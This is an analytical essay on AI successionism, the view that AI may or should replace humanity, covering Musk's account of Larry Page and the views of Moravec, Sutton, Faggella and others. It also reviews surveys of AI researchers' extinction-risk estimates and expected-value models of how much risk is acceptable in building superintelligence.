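In late April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified about his conversation with Page. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk called that insane, and that Page called him a "speciesist", someone prejudiced in favour of his own species.

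If Page said this and meant it, a founder of a major AI company was content for humanity to die out. Others have defended successionism in their own names, but most want something milder than what Musk described.

### Musk's account of Larry Page

Musk had a lot to gain from the story. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's alleged betrayal of a mission to protect humanity, and the quarrel with Page explained how that mission began. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". The argument took place in 2015, and Musk says that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. The oath adds little weight, because it would be very hard to prove that someone had lied about a private talk eleven years earlier. The blogger thezvi,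 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, also calls Musk an "unreliable narrator" who often makes plainly false statements.

Musk's story predates the trial, though. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls it "oft-told", and an earlier version, in Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, does not seem to depend on him. Tegmark published it before Musk left OpenAI, and he also says Page called Musk a speciesist. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Émile Torres quotes Page as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" for the cosmos, and as being almost sure of a good outcome so long as nobody tries to stop or enslave digital minds. Those words appear to be Tegmark's summary of Page's side of the argument, so they should not be quoted as Page's own.

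In Tegmark's version, Page expects digital minds to turn out well and doesn't say that human extinction would be fine. Musk partly supported this account when he told the court that Page had predicted a utopia. The insult is therefore well supported, but Musk seems to be the only source for the remark about extinction. Page may have said it, perhaps as a retort to a hypothetical question in a heated argument. He doesn't appear to have replied publicly. He probably thought that digital minds would be legitimate heirs to humanity, but the evidence that he would have accepted everyone's death is weak.

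Musk has since moved towards the view he called insane. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and some reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball read the post the same way, but he works for OpenAI, which Musk had sued.

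The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, and Musk seems to expect humans to lose control of AI but still want them to survive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still warns about the dangers of AI, and Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that in December he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive. Earlier in the year, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that humans would not control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. From that interview, thezvi concluded that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive", although Musk also called himself "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

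### Moravec, de Garis, Sutton and Faggella

The image of machines as humanity's children came from Hans Moravec. In passages from *Mind Children* reproduced on organism.earth, he looked forward to a culture that could evolve "independently of human biology and its limitations", passing from one generation of machines to the next. He also described a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", as quoted in You On AI Field Guide's *Mind Children*.

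Moravec imagined humanity being "usurped" peacefully, with something like a pension. Around 1993, in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposed lowering the retirement age in steps until it reached birth, with taxes on companies run by robots supporting everyone. Much later, he expected computation spreading across the universe to absorb whole planets and their living things, which might carry on as simulations, "oblivious to their new status". People would survive this only if a simulated person is the same person as the original; otherwise, Moravec was describing human extinction.

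Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005) calls people who want to build god-like machines "Cosmists" and those who would stop them "Terrans", and predicts a war between them that kills billions. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but presented the book as a warning. He assumed that most people would never agree to hand over the world to machines, a problem that gentler accounts of succession tend to ignore.

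Richard Sutton carries more weight among AI researchers today. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and AI companies use it to train their models. In an interview with Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
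2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first and last steps are the doubtful ones. Governments could restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Humans dominate other animals largely because they are cleverer, but the cleverest humans seldom run countries. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good. Sutton accepts this and says some possible outcomes are bad.

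Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his argument that it is inevitable. He considers the current situation "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were kin. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but thought it presumptuous for one species to insist on controlling it. He added that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people who refused it would get it anyway.

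Sutton has been harsher elsewhere, with Truthdig quoting him as saying that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that people should "embrace and prepare for" succession rather than resist it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at the University of Toronto that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He is right if the systems have interests, but a system can be powerful without having any.

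Daniel Faggella is a market researcher who hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity. He says that the only moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", which he defines as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly prefer it to control the government in humanity's place. A machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would not qualify. In an interview, he and Wright (2026) discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. Much of his argument is circular, because he defines a worthy successor as one you would prefer. It is still unclear whether anyone can build such an intelligence, and how people could recognise it before giving it power that they could not take back.

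### The argument for replacement

These writers differ in tone, but they mostly rely on the same argument:

1. Value lies in minds and what they experience or achieve, not in the species they belong to.
2. Some possible artificial minds could hold much more value than human minds.
3. A world with more value in it is better, whoever loses by the change.
4. So replacing humanity with such minds could be a gain.

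The first premise is the most plausible. If friendly, intelligent aliens landed, it would be wrong to torture them merely because they weren't human. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel objects that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". She means that nobody measures worth from outside, so humans need not defer to a supposedly higher being, much as parents need not love the most gifted child in the class more than their own. This is a good reason to protect humanity, but not to mistreat other minds. The premise also doesn't favour machines, because more than eight billion human minds count too.

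Much less is known about the second premise. A system that outperforms every mathematician may still feel nothing, because intelligence is not the same as experience. Faggella has written that "whatever carries the most sentience" should be in charge, but nobody knows how to measure sentience in a machine or compare the amount in two different minds. If the successors had no experiences, replacing humanity with them would destroy everything the argument is meant to promote. The argument also faces a moral difficulty, since most people don't think that a genius, or someone with unusually intense feelings, has a stronger right to life than anyone else.

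The third premise is the weakest. Killing a person and replacing them with a happier one is murder, even if total happiness goes up. Gradual replacement partly avoids this objection, since each human generation already dies and makes way for the next, but only if people live out their lives and choose not to have human successors.

Replacement also has to beat a world in which humans and machines both exist. Suppose that humans keep a share *s* of all resources, and that each unit of resources produces value *h* in human hands and *m* in machine hands. The two worlds are then worth

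shared world = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

machines alone = *m*

and getting rid of the humans gains *s* × (*m* − *h*), which is always less than the fraction *s* of what the machines would produce alone. Successionists expect AI to spread among the stars, where the Earth is a vanishingly small share of what is available. If *s* is a billionth, extinction improves the future by less than a billionth. Only someone who gives almost no weight to the people who would die could think that worth doing. The argument might justify making room for artificial minds, but it gives very little reason to want humans gone.

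Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that posthumans would see ordinary people as useless consumers of resources and would not share the world with them for long. That would follow if posthumans were strict maximisers, who would want even the last billionth of the resources. They might instead value people for their own sake, in which case the
conclusion wouldn't follow, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would.

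### Extinction, gradual replacement and merger

Critics often treat three positions as one. They differ most in what happens to people who are alive when the change comes.

| Position | What happens to people | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be acceptable | They may all die, leaving only machines | An unnamed researcher quoted in Vox; Page, if Musk is right |
| Gradual replacement | They lose control, and machines inherit the future | Moravec, Sutton, Faggella |
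| Merger | They survive in an altered form | Altman, Thiel, Kurzweil |

Some people fit more than one row. Sutton wants to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" greater beings, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), and this covers both replacement and merger. Moravec also hoped for both. Musk told the court that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims at "AI-human symbiosis", a form of merger, but his October post leans towards replacement. Anthony Levandowski's peaceful transfer of control is closest to the second row, except that he hoped the machines would continue to care for people.

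Altman's writing on merging with machines is mainly about survival. Spritzler's *Beware of the New Silicon Valley Wannabe Transhuman Gods Amongst Us* reproduces a Guardian passage in which Altman predicts that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants" and warns that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. In 2018 he joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains so that someone could later digitise them. Altman said he assumed his own brain would be uploaded to the cloud, an extreme hope that shows he cares whether he lives.

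Peter Thiel's position caused more alarm. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces a June 2025 exchange in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When pressed, Thiel said humanity should survive, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people in heart, mind and "whole body", far more deeply than a change of sex does. So he hesitated at least partly because he wants humans to become something else.

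Torres also calls the merger camp "pro-extinctionist," because the present species would end if everyone became a digital being. This stretches the word, since the species might end without anybody dying if everyone chose to change and survived the process. The label fits better if only some people could take part, because the outcome may be little better than replacement for everybody left out. One biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that only a select group would make it through.

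Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence, yet he told an interviewer that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get god-like beings who cared about each other and were "having fun". He added that this is not the choice people face now. He therefore accepts much of the successionists' moral argument, but he objects to today's AI race because, unlike them, he expects the successors it produces to be worthless.

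### Cosmic purpose or plain ethics

The argument from premises does not depend on a god or on destiny. A utilitarian who believes that happiness matters wherever it occurs could accept every step, and someone could reject the argument without rejecting any religion. It takes on a religious element when people add that the universe is moving toward a goal and that humans have a duty to help it reach that goal.

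Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has called it a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Faggella describes consciousness as a flame for which humanity is only the present torch. He also writes of "potentia", which David Shapiro interprets as a spark of life that humans must pass on before stepping aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026). Shapiro, who used to hold a similar view, compares Faggella's version to a divine mandate.

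Sutton falls in between. He describes four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) calls AI the "inevitable next big step" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride. Sutton also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", a phrase the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used to mean impartiality, the ordinary ethical idea that one person's good matters no more than another's. But a sequence of stages is only a description, and it gives people no duty to bring about the next one. Physicists expect a much later stage in which the stars have burnt out, so a later stage isn't necessarily a better one.

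The three positions also resemble different parts of religion. Believers in merger expect to escape death, so their view is much closer to salvation. Accepting replacement is closer to self-sacrifice, because it means giving up the future to someone else and perhaps getting nothing in return. It is also not millenarian in the usual sense if humanity has no place in the perfected order.

### How many people in AI companies agree

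Samuel's report is the best first-hand evidence that anyone at an AI company accepts human extinction. In September 2025 she attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, whose guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it" if humans did not survive, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit.

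He was one man, and Samuel does not name him or his employer. People can attend a symposium without agreeing with it, and Samuel goes further than her evidence when she says this is "not a fringe view". She also cites Altman's post to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that reads more like banter between rivals than consent to human extinction.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that many of the people he talks to in the field believe "it would be good to wipe out people", and that he hears this "quite a lot". He described a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their child instead of to the AI of the future. Keeping to that would be a real sacrifice and a sign of sincerity, but plenty of young people who swear off children later change their minds. Lanier is also a critic of these ideas,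 and he gave no numbers for how common they are.

Other anecdotes describe milder views than welcoming AI as a successor. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports a guest's paraphrase of what the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, who all worked in AI. He said theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He expected people to upload their minds, so he was hoping for humans to merge with machines. In *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026) that humanity would permanently lose control to a superintelligence. He was resigned to this but did not welcome it. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

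Headlines can also blur the distinction between accepting humanity's replacement and hoping for it. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on an essay by David Price about the industry's "cheerful apocalyptics", but the article's text describes some of these people as "pretty okay with" humans being replaced or wiped out.

All these stories reached print because they were striking, and journalists have little reason to write about an engineer who wants humanity to survive. The stories show that some people who build AI accept or welcome replacement, and that a few say so in front of others, but they can't show what share of the workforce agrees. Faggella suggested that his audience was unusual when he welcomed Brad Carson, a former congressman who had come to argue that AI should remain a tool. He told Carson that this was "probably the only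 room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

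## Interviews and surveys of the people who build AI

Nobody seems to have reliably measured how common religious feeling about AGI is among the people who build it. That would require choosing people by a rule that doesn't favour the striking ones, asking them all the same questions and reporting how many refused to answer. Sociologists have interviewed technology workers about religion, but they didn't sample them in this way. Surveys that did sample AI scientists left religion out.

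### Aupers's interviews in Silicon Valley

In 2001 the cultural sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley and interviewed about 40 people who worked on computing, nanotechnology, virtual reality and AI. In a 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame, he describes two patterns. In the first, people saw technology as a means of salvation that would end illness and eventually let them upload their minds and live forever. A programmer who called himself "Reason" told him, "I will become a god!" In the second, people saw computers as an opaque power that nobody fully controlled. A software designer in Sunnyvale predicted that AIs would be "our spirits", too complex to understand, and that people would have to bargain with them.

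The same person could hold both views. In *The Force Is Great* (2009), Aupers also attributed the speech about spirits to "Reason", so the most memorable line for each view may have come from one man.

The 2009 article draws on about 20 "technopagans", mostly programmers and software engineers who combined computing with modern paganism. Aupers chose them as a "strategically selected" case because they seemed to contradict the sociologist Max Weber's argument that science and technology drive mystery out of the world. They show that people with technical training can still see the world as mysterious, but he picked them for that outlook, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is among programmers. Most of those he names built virtual worlds, web pages or ordinary software rather than AI.

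The interviews at least predate the AI investment boom. Aupers concedes in the 2026 essay that the evidence for techno-religion is "overly anecdotal", but he thinks scholars should respond by developing better concepts and methods.

### Why opacity might produce awe

Aupers uses the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's study of fishing in the Trobriand Islands to explain why people who understand computers can still feel awe at them. The islanders relied on skill alone in the shallow lagoon, which they knew thoroughly, but also used magic on the open sea, where skill could fail them. On this account, people turn to magic where their technical knowledge runs out, so the same person can think practically in one situation and magically in another. Robert Marett, another early anthropologist, used the word "awe" for the emotion behind this, a mixture of fascination and fear.

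Programmers reach the limit of their knowledge too. Lorry Wood could describe most of what goes on inside a PC, but told Aupers that this knowledge did not extend down to "where all the zeroes meet the ones". René Vega, a programmer at Apple, tested each part of a system methodically, then put the parts together and watched the whole do things that were not in its specification. He called this "profoundly spiritual". A programmer named Bryndis spoke of the "Frankenstein fear" of pushing the button and finding she had made a monster.

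Modern AI fits this theory better than the software of 2001. Engineers write the procedure that trains a model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and engineers often learn what it can do only by testing it. If opacity produces awe, developers should feel more awe now than they did in 2001.

But opacity can't be the whole explanation. One interviewee got "a delightful sense of elevation" from writing HTML, the code for web pages, which is one of the most predictable parts of computing. That sounds like ordinary pleasure in making things. Some of the magical language may also have been borrowed, since a study that Aupers cites found explicitly magical vocabulary in 36% of 175 *Time* magazine articles on computer technology. And doctors don't become mystics by prescribing drugs whose workings they don't fully understand. At best, opacity explains why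 someone might fear a machine and want to bargain with it. The hope of salvation rests on nearly the opposite feeling, a confidence that technology can master anything.

### The religion of technology workers

The few figures that link religion to technology work measure how many pagans work with computers, not how many computer workers are pagans. Aupers cites a 1985 survey in which 16% of American neopagans worked in computing, and a study of British neopagans that found about one in five. The share of computer workers who are pagans could be much smaller. For example, if there were 100,000 pagans and two million computer workers (both invented totals), 16% of the pagans would be 16,000 people, or 0.8% of the workers.

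No known survey covers the religious affiliation of AI company staff. The only available evidence is Avital Balwit's impression, given in The Free Press, that most have none. A survey would be of limited help, because it would not show whether engineers with no religion had put AI in its place.

Later interview research has dealt with work rather than AGI. The sociologist Carolyn Chen, who wrote *Work Pray Code*, told the magazine Common Good that she began by interviewing people at yoga studios, much as she had once interviewed religious converts. They kept bringing up work, she said. The interview describes the tech workplace as providing benefits that people used to get from a church. Devotion to the workplace could explain some of the fervour at OpenAI without any belief about AGI, because an engineer could be just as devoted to a payroll software company.

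### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey, which took place in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

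The most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and across three versions of the question 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Answers varied widely, with the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

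People often leave out part of the survey question when they report its result. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But a researcher could also answer 10% if the outcome they had in mind was people living on comfortably with no say in their future.

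AI Impacts has also asked about hopes. In the 2016 round, 352 respondents divided their probability among five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Apocalyptic writers also describe both a catastrophe and a paradise, but unlike most of these researchers, they claim to know what the outcome will be.

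The researchers' forecasts also seem too changeable to be a doctrine. In the 2024 round, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, they gave 2098. A group with a settled belief about when the old order will end would probably not move the date by 56 years because of a question's wording. In 2016, the date for all tasks was 2061, and its largest change came between 2022 and 2023, around the arrival of ChatGPT. Such a change could come from following the evidence or from being caught up in a craze.

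### Who answers, and who is missing

Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply, and those who worry about AI may be keener to answer. Suppose a share *q* of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are *k* times as likely to reply as others. The true share is then

*q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)).

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where *k* is 3. In that case, the share of researchers in the 2023 round who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster would fall from 40% to roughly 20%. The same correction would reduce the 2024 figure from 51% to about 26%, which is still a large minority.

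The real bias is probably smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the team paid participants, and that 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so enthusiasts did not produce that result. But the number is also weaker evidence of belief, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have convictions about it.

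A more serious problem is that the sample probably contains too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks so because those companies now publish less in the venues where the team finds participants. Researchers also couldn't learn much about a few dozen senior leaders from any general survey of this kind, even if they all replied.

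In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released filmed interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and adds that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, says a superintelligence would have almost godlike power, and he doesn't want anyone to build one that nobody controls. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

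This kind of selection can greatly change the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or disempowerment. The mean among researchers in 2023 was 16.2%.

### Smaller surveys

Other surveys asked different questions of different groups. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate according to AI Impacts. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

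| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | The same | Median 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Over 4,000 (4%) | Main concern, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| Cybernews | 103 | Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
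| *Svenska Dagbladet* | 50 | Chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, and some thought no estimate possible |

The 3% suggests that most AI researchers don't think first of the end of the world. It doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since someone can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about something else. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of the Cybernews respondents expected a good long-run effect on humanity and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

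In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Some sceptics may therefore have dismissed existential risk without encountering the arguments for it. Experts unfamiliar with the safety literature are also less likely to have absorbed a shared creed from it.

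### What a probability leaves out

Two researchers can both answer 10% even if one dreads the outcome and the other finds it acceptable because it would bring about a race of superior successors. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask whether they long for the change, whether they think it is destined to happen, and what evidence would change their minds. Psychologists have surveyed the general public with the End of World Beliefs Scale, but nobody appears to have given it to the staff of an AI company.

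Field's survey came closer than most to identifying faith in AGI because it asked what respondents wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the question, which asked when people should build AGI and offered options from never to as fast as possible. But someone might choose the fastest option either out of faith or because she has a sick child and hopes for a cure.

AI Impacts also asked which pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, at least 17% must have done so without choosing a slower pace, if both sets of answers represent the same population. This seems to reflect a high tolerance for risk, although some of them may think that a slower pace wouldn't make AI any safer. The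 figures don't show whether religious hope influenced their answers.

### How common it is

Many AI researchers think AI could be catastrophic. About half of the published researchers who replied to a survey in 2024 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. After a severe correction for non-response, the share among everyone invited would be perhaps a quarter. Far fewer are confident of catastrophe, since only 26% of those who replied put the chance at 25% or more.

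Surveys give at most a rough upper limit on how many AI researchers treat AGI as a quasi-religious concern. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of published researchers, 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest". Someone who had organised their life around the coming of AGI would almost certainly say at least that much, and most of those who said it were probably just interested. The true share was therefore probably below one in ten, and may have been far below. This limit could be too low if some believers care about building AGI but think little about its effects on society, and interest has probably grown since 2023. Literal worship must be rarer still, since the public record contains only a handful of cases.

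These findings may not apply to the leading laboratories. Many of OpenAI's early recruits already believed in AGI, so the share of believers there was probably higher, but nobody has measured it. Even an accurate percentage would be of little use for the executives who decide how fast to build, because it matters which of them are believers.

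## How a promised paradise changes the calculation of acceptable risk

AI researchers who see a serious chance of catastrophe and still don't prefer a slower pace may have thought carefully about the risk. Someone who expects AI to bring a paradise can accept a large risk of extinction after an ordinary expected-value calculation, which weights each outcome by its probability.

### Building now or never

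Let life as it is be worth 1, extinction 0, and life after a successful superintelligence *G*. If building it would kill everyone with probability *p*, then building is worth (1 − *p*)*G* and never building is worth 1. Building is better when

(1 − *p*)*G* > 1, which means *p* < 1 − 1/*G*.

The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk threshold. Someone who thinks success would make life 10% better (*G* = 1.1) should accept a risk of up to about 9%. The threshold rises to 50% if success would make life twice as good, and to 99% if it would make life a hundred times as good. The young Yudkowsky, who seemed willing to accept at least a 90% risk, only needed to believe that success would be ten times as good as the present. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to build AGI because they expect different benefits from success.

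### Building now or later

Most people who want to slow AI down would be content to build it later. Suppose that waiting cuts the risk from *p* to *q* but loses a share *d* of the value of success, perhaps because some people die before it arrives. Waiting is better when (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*G* exceeds (1 − *p*)*G*. *G* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*.

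Suppose the chance of failure is 20% if developers build now (*p*) and 10% if they wait (*q*), and the delay loses 1% of the value (*d*). Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1% of a guaranteed success, and building now is worth 80%. Waiting is better whether paradise is twice as good as ordinary life or two million times as good. Building now would be better only if the delay lost more than about 11% of the value.

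A huge promise is therefore a reason to build AI at some point, but not to hurry. To justify hurrying, a person also has to believe that a lot would be lost by waiting, that waiting would not make AI much safer, or that delay is impossible.

How much is lost by delay depends on whom the paradise is for. If it is for people alive today, and they have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, then cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% justifies waiting up to about four and a half years. If it is for a civilisation that will fill the galaxy for billions of years, a decade's delay loses almost nothing, so patience makes sense. People who hope to escape their own death therefore have more reason to hurry than people who hope for this larger future.

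### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra goods, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

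How long people should run the AI before stopping depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer, which economists often measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain and a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year, they should never start, with either value of γ. Jones says that the yearly risks are "completely made up".

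In a second model the risk comes all at once, when people first adopt the AI. Jones also lets AI make everyone infinitely rich immediately, or halve death rates so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
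| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The middle row shows how little infinite wealth may be worth. When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions put the welfare of an average American today at 6, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. Ordinary economic growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, so infinite wealth has a *G* of only about 1.08 in the first formula.

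Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra cars do. Giving more weight to the distant future widens this difference. With infinite wealth and γ at 2 or 3, it raises the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves death rates, but reduces it to about 3% or less if AI does not. An AI leader who reasons this way would accept far more risk for the doubled human lifespan Amodei hopes for than for the space colony Altman hopes for.

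*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*) leaves out the option of waiting while researchers reduce the danger, but acknowledges that delay may be best. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds a pause to the model. After an error in its code was corrected, it found that some pause was best under certain assumptions. Similar economics can also support heavy spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

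### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence, so his latest paper surprised some of his readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die of something anyway. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400, or 35 times as many. Launching now would then give people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, that limit would be 33%.

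Bostrom then allows for waiting. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀, and safety research makes it decay at a rate *r*. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. Rearranged, this means that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

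(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is about 19%. Reaching that threshold takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%, and eight months from 20%.

The paradise is the same as before, but the option of waiting has lowered the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%. Making the paradise better barely changes this threshold, which would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2% if success abolished death entirely. Bostrom similarly notes that a quality of life 10,000 times better than today's would not bring the best launch date much closer than a more modest improvement would. But if research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the threshold goes back to 97%. Believing that waiting is useless therefore raises the acceptable risk far more than believing in a better paradise does.

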